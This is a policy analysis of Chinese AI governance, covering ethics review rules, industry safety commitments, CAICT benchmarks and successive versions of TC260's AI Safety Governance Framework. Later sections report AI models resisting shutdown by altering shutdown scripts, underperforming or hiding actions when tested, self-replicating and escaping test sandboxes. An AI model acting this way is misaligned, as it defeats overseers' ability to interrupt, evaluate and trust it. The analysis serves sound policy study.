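Suppose a private Chinese company plans to train a general-purpose model for a public chatbot. Its researchers think the finished model might be able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, or to copy itself to other machines without permission.

The measures cover the project. Article 2 applies to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to life, health or public order, and a pathogen threatens all three. Self-copying is a less clear case, but a model that spreads across other people's computers would plausibly disturb public order. The company should therefore apply for ethics review before it trains the model.

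The application is the first weak point. Under Article 12, applicants describe the risks arising from the model's "expected application", which here is answering questions from the public. Using the model to make a pathogen would be misuse, and the model might copy itself without anyone using it for that purpose. An honest company would describe both dangers anyway, but a less careful one could submit a full assessment of bias and privacy without mentioning either danger, and argue that it had answered the question.

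If the committee knows about the dangers, it can do a lot to address them. The risks are far above those of daily life, so the project needs a full meeting. The clause on well-being is the best basis for dealing with the pathogen, because it lets members weigh the risks against the benefits. They could invite a biosecurity expert, ask the company to remove certain virology papers from the training data, and make release depend on a test of how much the model helps novices.

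For research on self-copying, an ethics committee could use the clause on controllability, which covers continuous monitoring and emergency plans. It could require isolated test machines, full logs and a tested way to shut the model down, or it could refuse the project. Shanghai AI Laboratory already ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, measuring self-replication in 21 language models. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China.

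All these demands would be the committee's own, because Article 15 does not mention weapons, dangerous capabilities, self-copying or a threshold at which training should stop. Even its sentence about intervening in a system's operation refers to users, but a model that copies itself during training would be a problem for the developer's staff before it had any users.

The list does not include pathogens or self-copying, but the project would probably still trigger the second review because a popular chatbot can influence public opinion, which puts it in the second category. The third category might apply if the company meant the model to make decisions by itself in a hospital or a power station, but a general ability to act autonomously does not seem to be enough.

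The exemption could then cancel this review, because a public chatbot normally has to be registered with the CAC, and the outside panel is unnecessary if officials there also check ethics. But the two checks happen at different times. Legal 500 explains that providers register before they launch a service, and that the generative AI rules exclude research and development that the public cannot use. A check at launch might still be in time for the pathogen, as long as nobody had stolen or published the model. It could be too late for self-copying, which might happen on the company's own servers months earlier. Officials who mainly check for politically sensitive content might also miss both dangers.

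If the panel does meet, the two reviews together take about 60 days without extensions. After approval, the company would have to tell the committee if tests during training showed that the model was more dangerous than expected. This is probably the most useful duty in the measures for a case like this, because nobody can predict all of a model's abilities before training it. But it relies on the company to run the tests and report unfavorable results about its own product.

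### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

China also wrote AI ethics into statute on 28 October 2025, when it revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

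The legislators put ethics norms and risk assessment side by side, as in the 2017 plan, without making one depend on the other. Article 20 would allow ethics norms to cover frontier risk, or regulators to deal with it entirely through risk assessment.

The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers. Legal 500 agrees that the article sets no detailed obligations but argues that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. Both are right, and the lack of new duties matters more for the company in the example. The ethics measures list the Cybersecurity Law among those that authorities can use to punish violations, but a company can hardly violate an article that only tells the state what to do, so officials would need to use another clause.

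### The case for review before training

Much of the case for ethics review is that it covers AI research, before a model becomes a product. Frontier risk needs a check at this stage because a model can already be stolen or escape. Chinese AI regulation focuses on companies that provide services, with exemptions for scientific research and open-source models, according to a *Science* article by leading legal scholars and industry experts that AI Safety in China summarises.

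It would also be easy to adapt, because MIIT and MOST can change the list of projects that need a second review whenever they think it necessary, without rewriting the measures. To send outside experts projects on models that might substantially help someone make a biological weapon or might copy themselves, officials would need to add one line to the list and narrow the exemption for registered services.

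Officials had some reason to consider loss of control, since the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank under MIIT, had listed it in April 2025 as one of five types of ethical risk from AI. A year later, the ministry's measures had no such category. If the ethics institutions had incorporated concern about frontier risk into their own processes, one would expect it to appear in the measures' list.

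Some researchers who studied ethics review have proposed stronger oversight by a regulator that, unlike a company's ethics committee, does not work for the company seeking approval. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose drafting group was investigating the state of AI ethics review in China. According to Legal 500, the proposal includes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities.

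### Project scope, reviewers and in-house committees

Reviewing one project at a time suits a general-purpose model less well than a clinical trial, which has a fixed plan and an end date. Other people can fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or, if the company publishes it, run it abroad, where the measures do not apply. A later Chinese project that uses the model might need its own review, but that committee would see only the later project. Organisations that work together can also accept each other's decisions, so a lenient committee could in effect approve a project for all of them.

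There is little evidence on how ethics committees have worked, and the best of it comes from medicine, where they have existed much longer. Liu Junrong, who heads a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. Liu thought that members needed both subject expertise and ethical awareness, that a committee without the expertise should at least hire independent advisers, and that researchers had to follow the approved plan in practice. These are one expert's judgements, and Liu gave no figures. If hospital committees struggle to review work on brain implants and stem cells, a new committee at a software company will probably struggle to review virology.

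Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued more broadly in November 2026 that ethics has plenty of consensus but not enough action, because its principles are hard to apply without concrete measures. Jiang was speaking at the founding of China's first national society for the ethics of science and technology, as reported by Science and Technology Daily. The criticism fits Article 15 well, because two committees could reasonably interpret "reasonably balanced" risks and benefits in opposite ways.

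This vagueness is more serious because the review committee is in-house. A company appoints and pays the people who judge its most valuable project, and they know that a refusal could set it back months against its competitors. The duty to protect the committee's independence helps a little, as do annual reports to a national platform and channels for reporting violations. The second review is the main outside check, but the company in the example might well avoid it.

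New committees have so far dealt with more familiar subjects. The social network Soul App set one up in June 2026, and 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) introduces it by describing the problem of AI that keeps young users company and influences their decisions. MIIT has similar priorities. In May it launched a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) includes algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. By late August the ministry was organising trial reviews in several cities, according to The Beijing News.

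The pilot could make reviewers better at their job. Its plans include at least five standards, a database of past cases and new technical tools, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. CAICT and another standards institute also intend to write standards on risk assessment and on the skills reviewers need. They could add tests for dangerous capabilities to these standards without any change to the measures.

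## The industry alliance's 2019 pledge and its 2024 safety commitments

CAICT, the think tank helping to write standards for ethics review, has worked on voluntary promises for longer, through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The alliance has repeatedly asked China's AI companies to regulate themselves. It drafted a pledge on AI ethics in May 2019 and launched safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed the commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Because both documents come from AIIA, it is fairly easy to see what the alliance kept from the ethics period.

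### The draft pledge of 2019

AIIA released its draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019, six days after the Beijing AI Principles, and took comments until the end of June. DigiChina, which translated the draft, thought the alliance looked "pseudo-official" because a group of institutions led by CAICT had launched it in 2017. By 2019 the alliance had more than 250 ordinary members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. DigiChina could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

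Most of the 18 articles resemble the other ethics documents of that year. Members would protect privacy, avoid discrimination, explain how their systems reach decisions and carry out ethics reviews. A few promises are more specific to business, such as developing insurance against harm from AI, retraining people whose jobs it had replaced, and trying to break up "platform monopolies".

Article 5 goes further on human control than the Beijing AI Principles or the national expert committee's principles. It requires that people can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the harmful effects of "loss of system control". The draft came two years before the committee's norms, which Sheehan regards as the first hint of frontier safety in Chinese policy, but it was an industry document, not policy. "Loss of system control" also probably meant failures of ordinary machines, such as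 self-driving cars or factory robots, since the rest of the article concerns robustness and tampering. Article 14 calls for continuing research on the potential risks of AI but doesn't mention AGI or more advanced systems.

### The six commitments of December 2024

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the 17 companies signed on 24 December 2024 and calls the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The signatories included the large internet companies, the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, two state-owned telecoms groups and a ByteDance subsidiary. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign. At least five of AIIA's 2019 vice-chairs signed, as did Megvii, whose Yin Qi had sat on the national expert committee.

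The table compares the 2019 draft pledge with the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The last column shows whether each 2024 clause more likely came from the pledge or from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. These attributions are judgements based on the wording, because the alliance's 2024 text cites neither document.

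| Subject | Draft pledge, 2019 | Commitments, 2024 | Likelier origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Ethics reviews and norms of behaviour for staff | A safety leader, specialised teams and risk management over the whole life cycle | Seoul |
| Testing | Evaluate security and potential risks; test algorithms for discrimination | Red-team models before release or update | Seoul |
| Data | Prevent leaks; give minors' data more protection | Detect data poisoning, encrypt operational data, control access | Pledge, with much more detail |
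| Infrastructure | Make systems more robust and harder to tamper with | Regular penetration tests and a plan for responding to incidents | Pledge, with much more detail |
| Transparency | Make decisions explainable and traceable | Tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and risks | Seoul |
| Research | Study the potential risks of AI | Study bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Both |
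| Human control | People can supervise a system and take it over | No requirement | None |
| Jobs and competition | Retrain workers; oppose platform monopolies | No requirement | None |
| Who checks | "Society's supervision" | "The oversight of all stakeholders" | Pledge |

The 2024 commitments are much more practical than the 2019 pledge. A company can show that it has a safety leader or that it tested a model before release, but few could show that they had enhanced people's well-being. However, AIIA set no minimum number of tests and no deadlines, and each company defines its own "realistic" risk baselines. The alliance asked for particular attention to a model's reasoning and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but it did not ask for tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. It named no inspector or penalty in either document.

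AIIA also dropped its 2019 promise that people can take over a system. The closest wording in the 2024 commitments is "uncontrollable elements", listed with bias and discrimination as a subject for research. The ethics pledge was therefore stronger on loss of control than the safety commitments.

### The commitments made at Seoul

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, although the organisers had approached others. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired AIIA's, because the specific promises are so similar and the language is sometimes identical. Singer also thinks China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching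 a domestic version in the Party's own vocabulary.

AIIA left out the central part of the Seoul text. As quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the text says companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. If they can't keep the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise but thought governments would eventually have to back it with regulation.

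The difference would matter to a company that finds its new model can help a novice make a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have set a limit on such help, and should withhold the model if its safeguards fail. Under AIIA's commitments, it should have a team that looks for such risks and should tell the public about them, but it could then release the model.

Singer suggests that the government saw red lines as too restrictive because it wanted AI to revive the economy and did not want to repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, and it would explain the omission without reference to the ethics period. AIIA's commitments cover data and infrastructure more fully than Seoul's. They also add a requirement for suitable precautions when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

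### Disclosures and later additions

CAICT soon followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk. According to Concordia AI, CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples, so it knew about foreign policies that include thresholds.

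In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they had done. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts 43 practices among them, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. That averages fewer than three practices per company across six commitments. CAICT treats testing as a future way to verify the disclosures, so in January 2026 the public still largely had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

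On 26 July 2025 CAICT also led the release of a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in the name of CnAISDA's members. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprinted a notice containing the full text. The drafters added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education, and rewrote the sixth so that companies would assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The drafters also removed the phrase about uncontrollable elements, so the revised text addresses frontier misuse more directly than the original but loss of control less directly.

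It is unclear who has accepted the new wording. Zhang and colleagues write that five more companies signed the July text, and CAICT counts 22 signatories to the December one. The 22 are probably the original 17 plus those five, but neither account shows that the original 17 agreed to the clause on misuse.

AIIA then turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

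### Companies with frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that twelve companies worldwide had published one by December 2025. In February 2025, two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu as signatories of the Seoul commitments (MLex, 2025). All three had thereby promised to publish a safety framework, but none had done so by December. They had also signed AIIA's commitments, which include no such promise.

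Some foreign companies broke the same promise. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had failed to publish a framework, and publishing one doesn't guarantee much, because companies can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve a collective problem.

Still, outsiders can see when a company weakens a published policy, but most of AIIA's signatories have published nothing comparable. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had released the results of risk evaluations. Some companies may do more in private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or help with cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results.

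### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT set out its own view of loss of control on 24 November 2025, in a long report that AI Safety in China summarises. The report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity (roughly, how developed the underlying technology is).

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Not given | High |
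| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |
| Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not given | Not given | Not given | Low |

CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these dangers.

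The ranking gives likelihood more weight than a simple calculation of expected harm would, though a busy ministry could reasonably start with the problems it already has. If a disaster is 1,000 times less likely than a data leak but would do 10,000 times as much damage, its expected harm is ten times as large. Maturity also overlaps with likelihood, because technology that doesn't exist yet is unlikely to cause harm soon, so AGI loses points twice for the same reason.

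The likelihoods are also hard to estimate, as CAICT admits in its January 2026 report for events such as the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. The same report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being switched off in 7 of 100 trials, and warns that the technology could get out of control as models advance. Seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox in Britain. That was a small failure and no sign of AGI, but it makes a low near-term estimate look less reliable than it did in 2025.

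### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT, AIIA and more than 30 other organisations run the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large models. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, notes that the benchmark's first version, from April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT therefore had some interest in hostile or power-seeking AI after the Bletchley summit but a month before the Seoul summit.

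The results CAICT published in 2025 were about more ordinary problems. All 15 language models it tested for hallucination made up facts in more than 10 per cent of cases. It also tested coding models, which matter more for frontier risk because they can help with cyberattacks. Ding had concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding the coding results.

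The tests covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. When testers without expertise asked for attack code, 32.7 per cent of attempts produced functional code, according to AI Safety in China, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

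All three developers had signed AIIA's commitments seven months before CAICT released these ratings. The results show that a company could sign, disclose its practices and still offer a model that gave novices working attack code. CAICT learned this by testing the models and could not have learned it from the companies' disclosures. The results don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because some of the models may be older than the commitments. CAICT also anonymised most of its results, so a customer would struggle to learn which models to avoid.

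On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. A new section on frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other additions cover agents and industries such as energy and finance. Concordia AI called the update the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far. Less than three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. The two decisions are compatible, since CAICT had also called for preparation in the ranking report, and adding a test category is much less burdensome than restricting a product.

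The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For the next round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories included coding models, smartphones and automated tests of agents. Concordia AI noticed that these categories covered only part of the new benchmark, and in spring 2026 it could not say when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks or publish the results.

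### Inherited or ordinary self-regulation

Companies outside China made very similar promises without building on a Chinese ethics pledge. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), American companies agreed to red-team their models internally and externally, and intended their promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. Voluntary measures have also preceded law abroad. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the leading companies had first done voluntarily.

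Singer sees a comparable sequence in China. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted the Joint Pledge. Singer believes this work laid the foundation for the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The working groups may well have had that influence, but the draft pledge mentions neither subject, and its clauses on fairness and transparency are so general that almost any later rule would be consistent with them.

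Testing is the strongest evidence that the 2024 commitments grew out of the 2019 pledge. Article 11 of the pledge asked members to make principles such as controllability and transparency more measurable, and to develop ways to assess them. CAICT's certificates for facial recognition followed in 2021 and its benchmark in 2024. In other countries, developers usually test their own models or choose outside groups to do it. In China, a single ministry think tank, CAICT, drafts the promises, collects the disclosures, runs the tests and issues the certificates. This arrangement gives the commitments more weight than their wording does, because companies have good reason to please a body so close to their regulator. But it owes more to AIIA's founding in 2017 as an alliance under a ministry's guidance than to what its members wrote about ethics.

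The six commitments of 2024 also omit the word "ethics" and are entirely about *anquan*, whereas the 2019 pledge mentions ethics repeatedly and includes ethics reviews. If the ethics period had shaped AIIA's work on frontier risk, some of that language should have survived. The alliance followed the Seoul text so closely that Chinese AI companies would probably have adopted self-regulation in 2024 even if AIIA had never drafted the pledge.

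The alliance later returned to the idea of stopping a system, but for a different reason. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or production data. Zhang and colleagues report that AIIA responded with guidance telling organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and shut down any risks as soon as they found them.

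## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, three months before the AIIA's safety commitments, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed 26 risks and measures against them. The last risk was that AI might copy itself and try to take control from people, a much plainer description of loss of control than the AIIA's. According to The Straits Times, the framework contained China's first explicit scenario of this kind.

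TC260 listed loss of control under "ethical risks", in the same short list as discrimination. That label would be expected if China's ethics institutions had channelled concern about frontier risk into their own categories. But the drafters may also have put it there because it fit nowhere else, and TC260 has rearranged the list in both later versions.

### Version 1.0: the last of the ethical risks

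TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased algorithms and poisoned training data, from risks that arise when people use it. The framework divides the second group into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

TC260 listed three ethical risks. AI could worsen discrimination and widen the gap between regions with and without the technology. It could upset the "traditional social order" by changing how people work and what they think about jobs, having children and education. And future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The official English text calls this last possibility "a risk", but in the Straits Times account, TC260 said more cautiously that it could not be ruled out. TC260 gave the subject one sentence and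 did not say what a system would have to be able to do to become a concern.

The AI Safety Governance Framework proposed two technical measures against ethical risks. The first is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and similar traits. The second is to equip AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. These controls could help if a system running a power grid misbehaved. They would probably do little about a model that copied itself out of a company's laboratory, since the laboratory may not count as a key sector. Neither measure mentions self-copying or power seeking.

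TC260 gave weapons misuse more attention than loss of control. It listed weapons misuse under real-world risks, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asked developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and to get better at tracing what people use their systems for. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks, which is fair on loss of control but a little harsh on weapons misuse.

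Discrimination is the only ethical risk in the framework with a measure that properly addresses it. Loss of control and upheaval in the social order have no measures of their own.

Version 1.0 uses the English phrase "loss of control" under real-world risks, where it refers to failures in systems such as self-driving cars and medical software after improper use or an outside attack. The document therefore covers two kinds of uncontrolled AI, and the committee classed only the speculative kind as an ethical risk.

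Several general provisions might help with both kinds. TC260 wanted systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity to be registered, though it gave no figure. It advised developers to test models in simulated environments and to find reliable alignment methods so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. Loss of control was officially an ethical risk, so on a strict reading the advice on alignment could cover it. But the sentence containing that advice starts with bias in models and training data, so its drafter was probably thinking of bias.

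In the framework, TC260 also told users in key sectors to make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control". TC260 wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which places the equivalent duty on developers. A hospital can supervise the software it buys, but it can do little about a dangerous model that a developer is still training.

### Version 2.0: derivative risks and circuit breakers

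The second version came out on 15 September 2025. TC260 added a third group, "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment. These include job losses, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias and threats to education, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The 2024 text has only the first two groups, although Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having the third.

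Loss of control and the item on social order both moved into the new group. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the revised wording, which keeps the sequence of acquiring resources, self-replication, self-awareness and power seeking, but puts sudden "leaps" in intelligence before it. Sudden leaps make the scenario harder to govern, because officials who plan to adjust their rules as the technology develops need some warning.

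The more important changes were outside the list of risks. TC260 adopted a new governing principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer found loss of control at the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI, where the drafters called for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". The drafters also added circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, a technical countermeasure that had been missing until then.

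A circuit breaker here is a way to cut off a system quickly. It should work well on an office agent that starts deleting files. It is less useful against the scenario in TC260's list, because operators can only cut off the copies they can reach, and a system that sought power might interfere with the circuit breaker. The measure is still an advance on 2024, when the committee had proposed nothing specific.

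Version 2.0 also has five risk grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Officials would grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. These factors suit a product already in use, such as a bank's chatbot, but a powerful model still in the laboratory has no customers and is not widely used, so two of the three factors would tend to lower its grade however dangerous it was.

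The AI Safety Governance Framework also uses the phrase "loss of control" for weapons. It warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which models pick up from broad training data and terrorists could then extract. This is a misuse risk, in which the AI system does what its user wants. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents would therefore overestimate the concern about AI that escapes human direction.

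Chinese commentators stressed the extreme risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought one of version 2.0's most important updates was that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to The Straits Times, an interpretation on the CAC's website mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

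These commentaries show how influential scholars understood the text, and the CAC was evidently content to publish these interpretations. They are weaker evidence of what officials will do first. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the main motive for binding rules. CAICT still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority two months later.

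### Version 3.0: from a scenario to reported behaviour

In version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 no longer relied on a scenario about the future. It wrote in the preface that AI was already showing signs of speeding up its own development through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. TC260 wanted people to be alert to the possibility that the speed and direction of progress would go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

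Version 2.0 of the framework calls for research on shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI, a term that does not appear in version 1.0. It also adds risks to human survival and development to those that require prompt action, alongside risks to national security and the public interest.

The principle on preventing loss of control now begins with AI agents behaving uncontrollably. It covers laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends by repeating the 2021 norms' clause on human control word for word. TC260 probably took the clause from the Global AI Governance Initiative. The clause followed a list of users' rights in the 2021 norms, but now comes straight after emergency response and the prevention of malicious use, which brings its meaning much closer to frontier safety.

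Much of what version 1.0 had called an ethical risk now comes under the safety of models. TC260 warned that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models carried on with a task after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to do so.
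- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some models broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The drafters concluded that such behaviour makes it harder for people to operate and interrupt AI and to trust safety test results. The first example is a problem for the circuit breakers of 2025, since a shutdown script is a simple circuit breaker, and the second is a problem for any policy that relies on evaluation, as TC260's does. The drafters also acknowledged that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that nobody can fix every copy after release.

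The framework places other loss-of-control risks under application risks. Version 3.0 adds entries on agents and robots, including the danger that one out-of-control robot could set off failures across a whole group. It also describes an agent that, while doing a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack a computer system and then carries out the attack itself. According to the framework, this could in serious cases cause a large cyber incident without warning.

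The broadest version of loss of control remains among the derivative risks. TC260 introduces these as AI's effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethical norms, and adds that AI might "even" escape human control. Ethics and loss of control are therefore still grouped together, two years after they shared a heading.

| Version | Category | Wording | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
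| 1.0, September 2024 | Application risks, under "ethical risks" | Future AI may gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control | Nothing specific; emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Derivative risks | The same sequence, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Circuit breakers and "one-click control"; final authority for humans |
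| 3.0, September 2026 | Escape from human control: derivative risks. Deception and refusal to shut down: model risks. Self-directed cyberattack: application risks | Reported cases of such behaviour, and a warning about recursive self-improvement | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; an appendix on managing agents |

Version 3.0 has three appendices. In Chinese, the one on agents is nine pages long, the one on risk grades three, and the one on trustworthy AI two. The technical safeguards against derivative risks fill only about a page, compared with two for inherent risks and three for application risks. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the drafters' general tendency to give the most space to problems that engineers can already work on.

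TC260's 90-page report on agents has a similar balance. It identifies 11 security threats, sorted by an agent's capacity for perception, planning, memory and action. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

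### Who writes the framework, and what force it has

The CAC has guided all three versions, but the named drafters have changed. For version 2.0, the CAC credited the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies. According to Sheehan and Singer, its acknowledgements include universities, leading laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei. The release notice for version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre.

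Staff of these two bodies explained version 3.0 to state media. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the support centre talks about gaps in testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Neither mentions ethics or AI escaping human control. Short comments in a news report are weak evidence, but both officials sound like cybersecurity specialists.

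The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn the text of version 2.0 into binding standards much faster.

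They have some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grades. Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 publishes an official English translation, but version 2.0 came out at a Chinese cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative.

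Because the framework has a domestic audience, officials are more likely to intend to use its passages on loss of control than if it were mostly diplomacy meant to reassure foreigners. A first indication came in May 2026, when the CAC jointly issued guidelines on agents, asking developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and giving users the final say over an agent's decisions. The appendix to version 2.0 had done much the same eight months earlier.

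### The AI safety working group

TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then a special group on emerging technologies had dealt with AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The chairman of WG9 is Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory and a former member of the national expert committee. Concordia AI lists four vice-chairs:

| Vice-chair | Institution |
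|---|---|
| Zhang Zhen | CNCERT |
| Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

Two of the five leaders, Zhou and Wei, have some connection to the ethics institutions. Wei is deputy director of Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI. The other three come from bodies that work on cybersecurity, policing and information technology evaluation. Zhou and Wei also run technical organisations that test AI models, and they could have been put in charge of safety standards for that reason alone.

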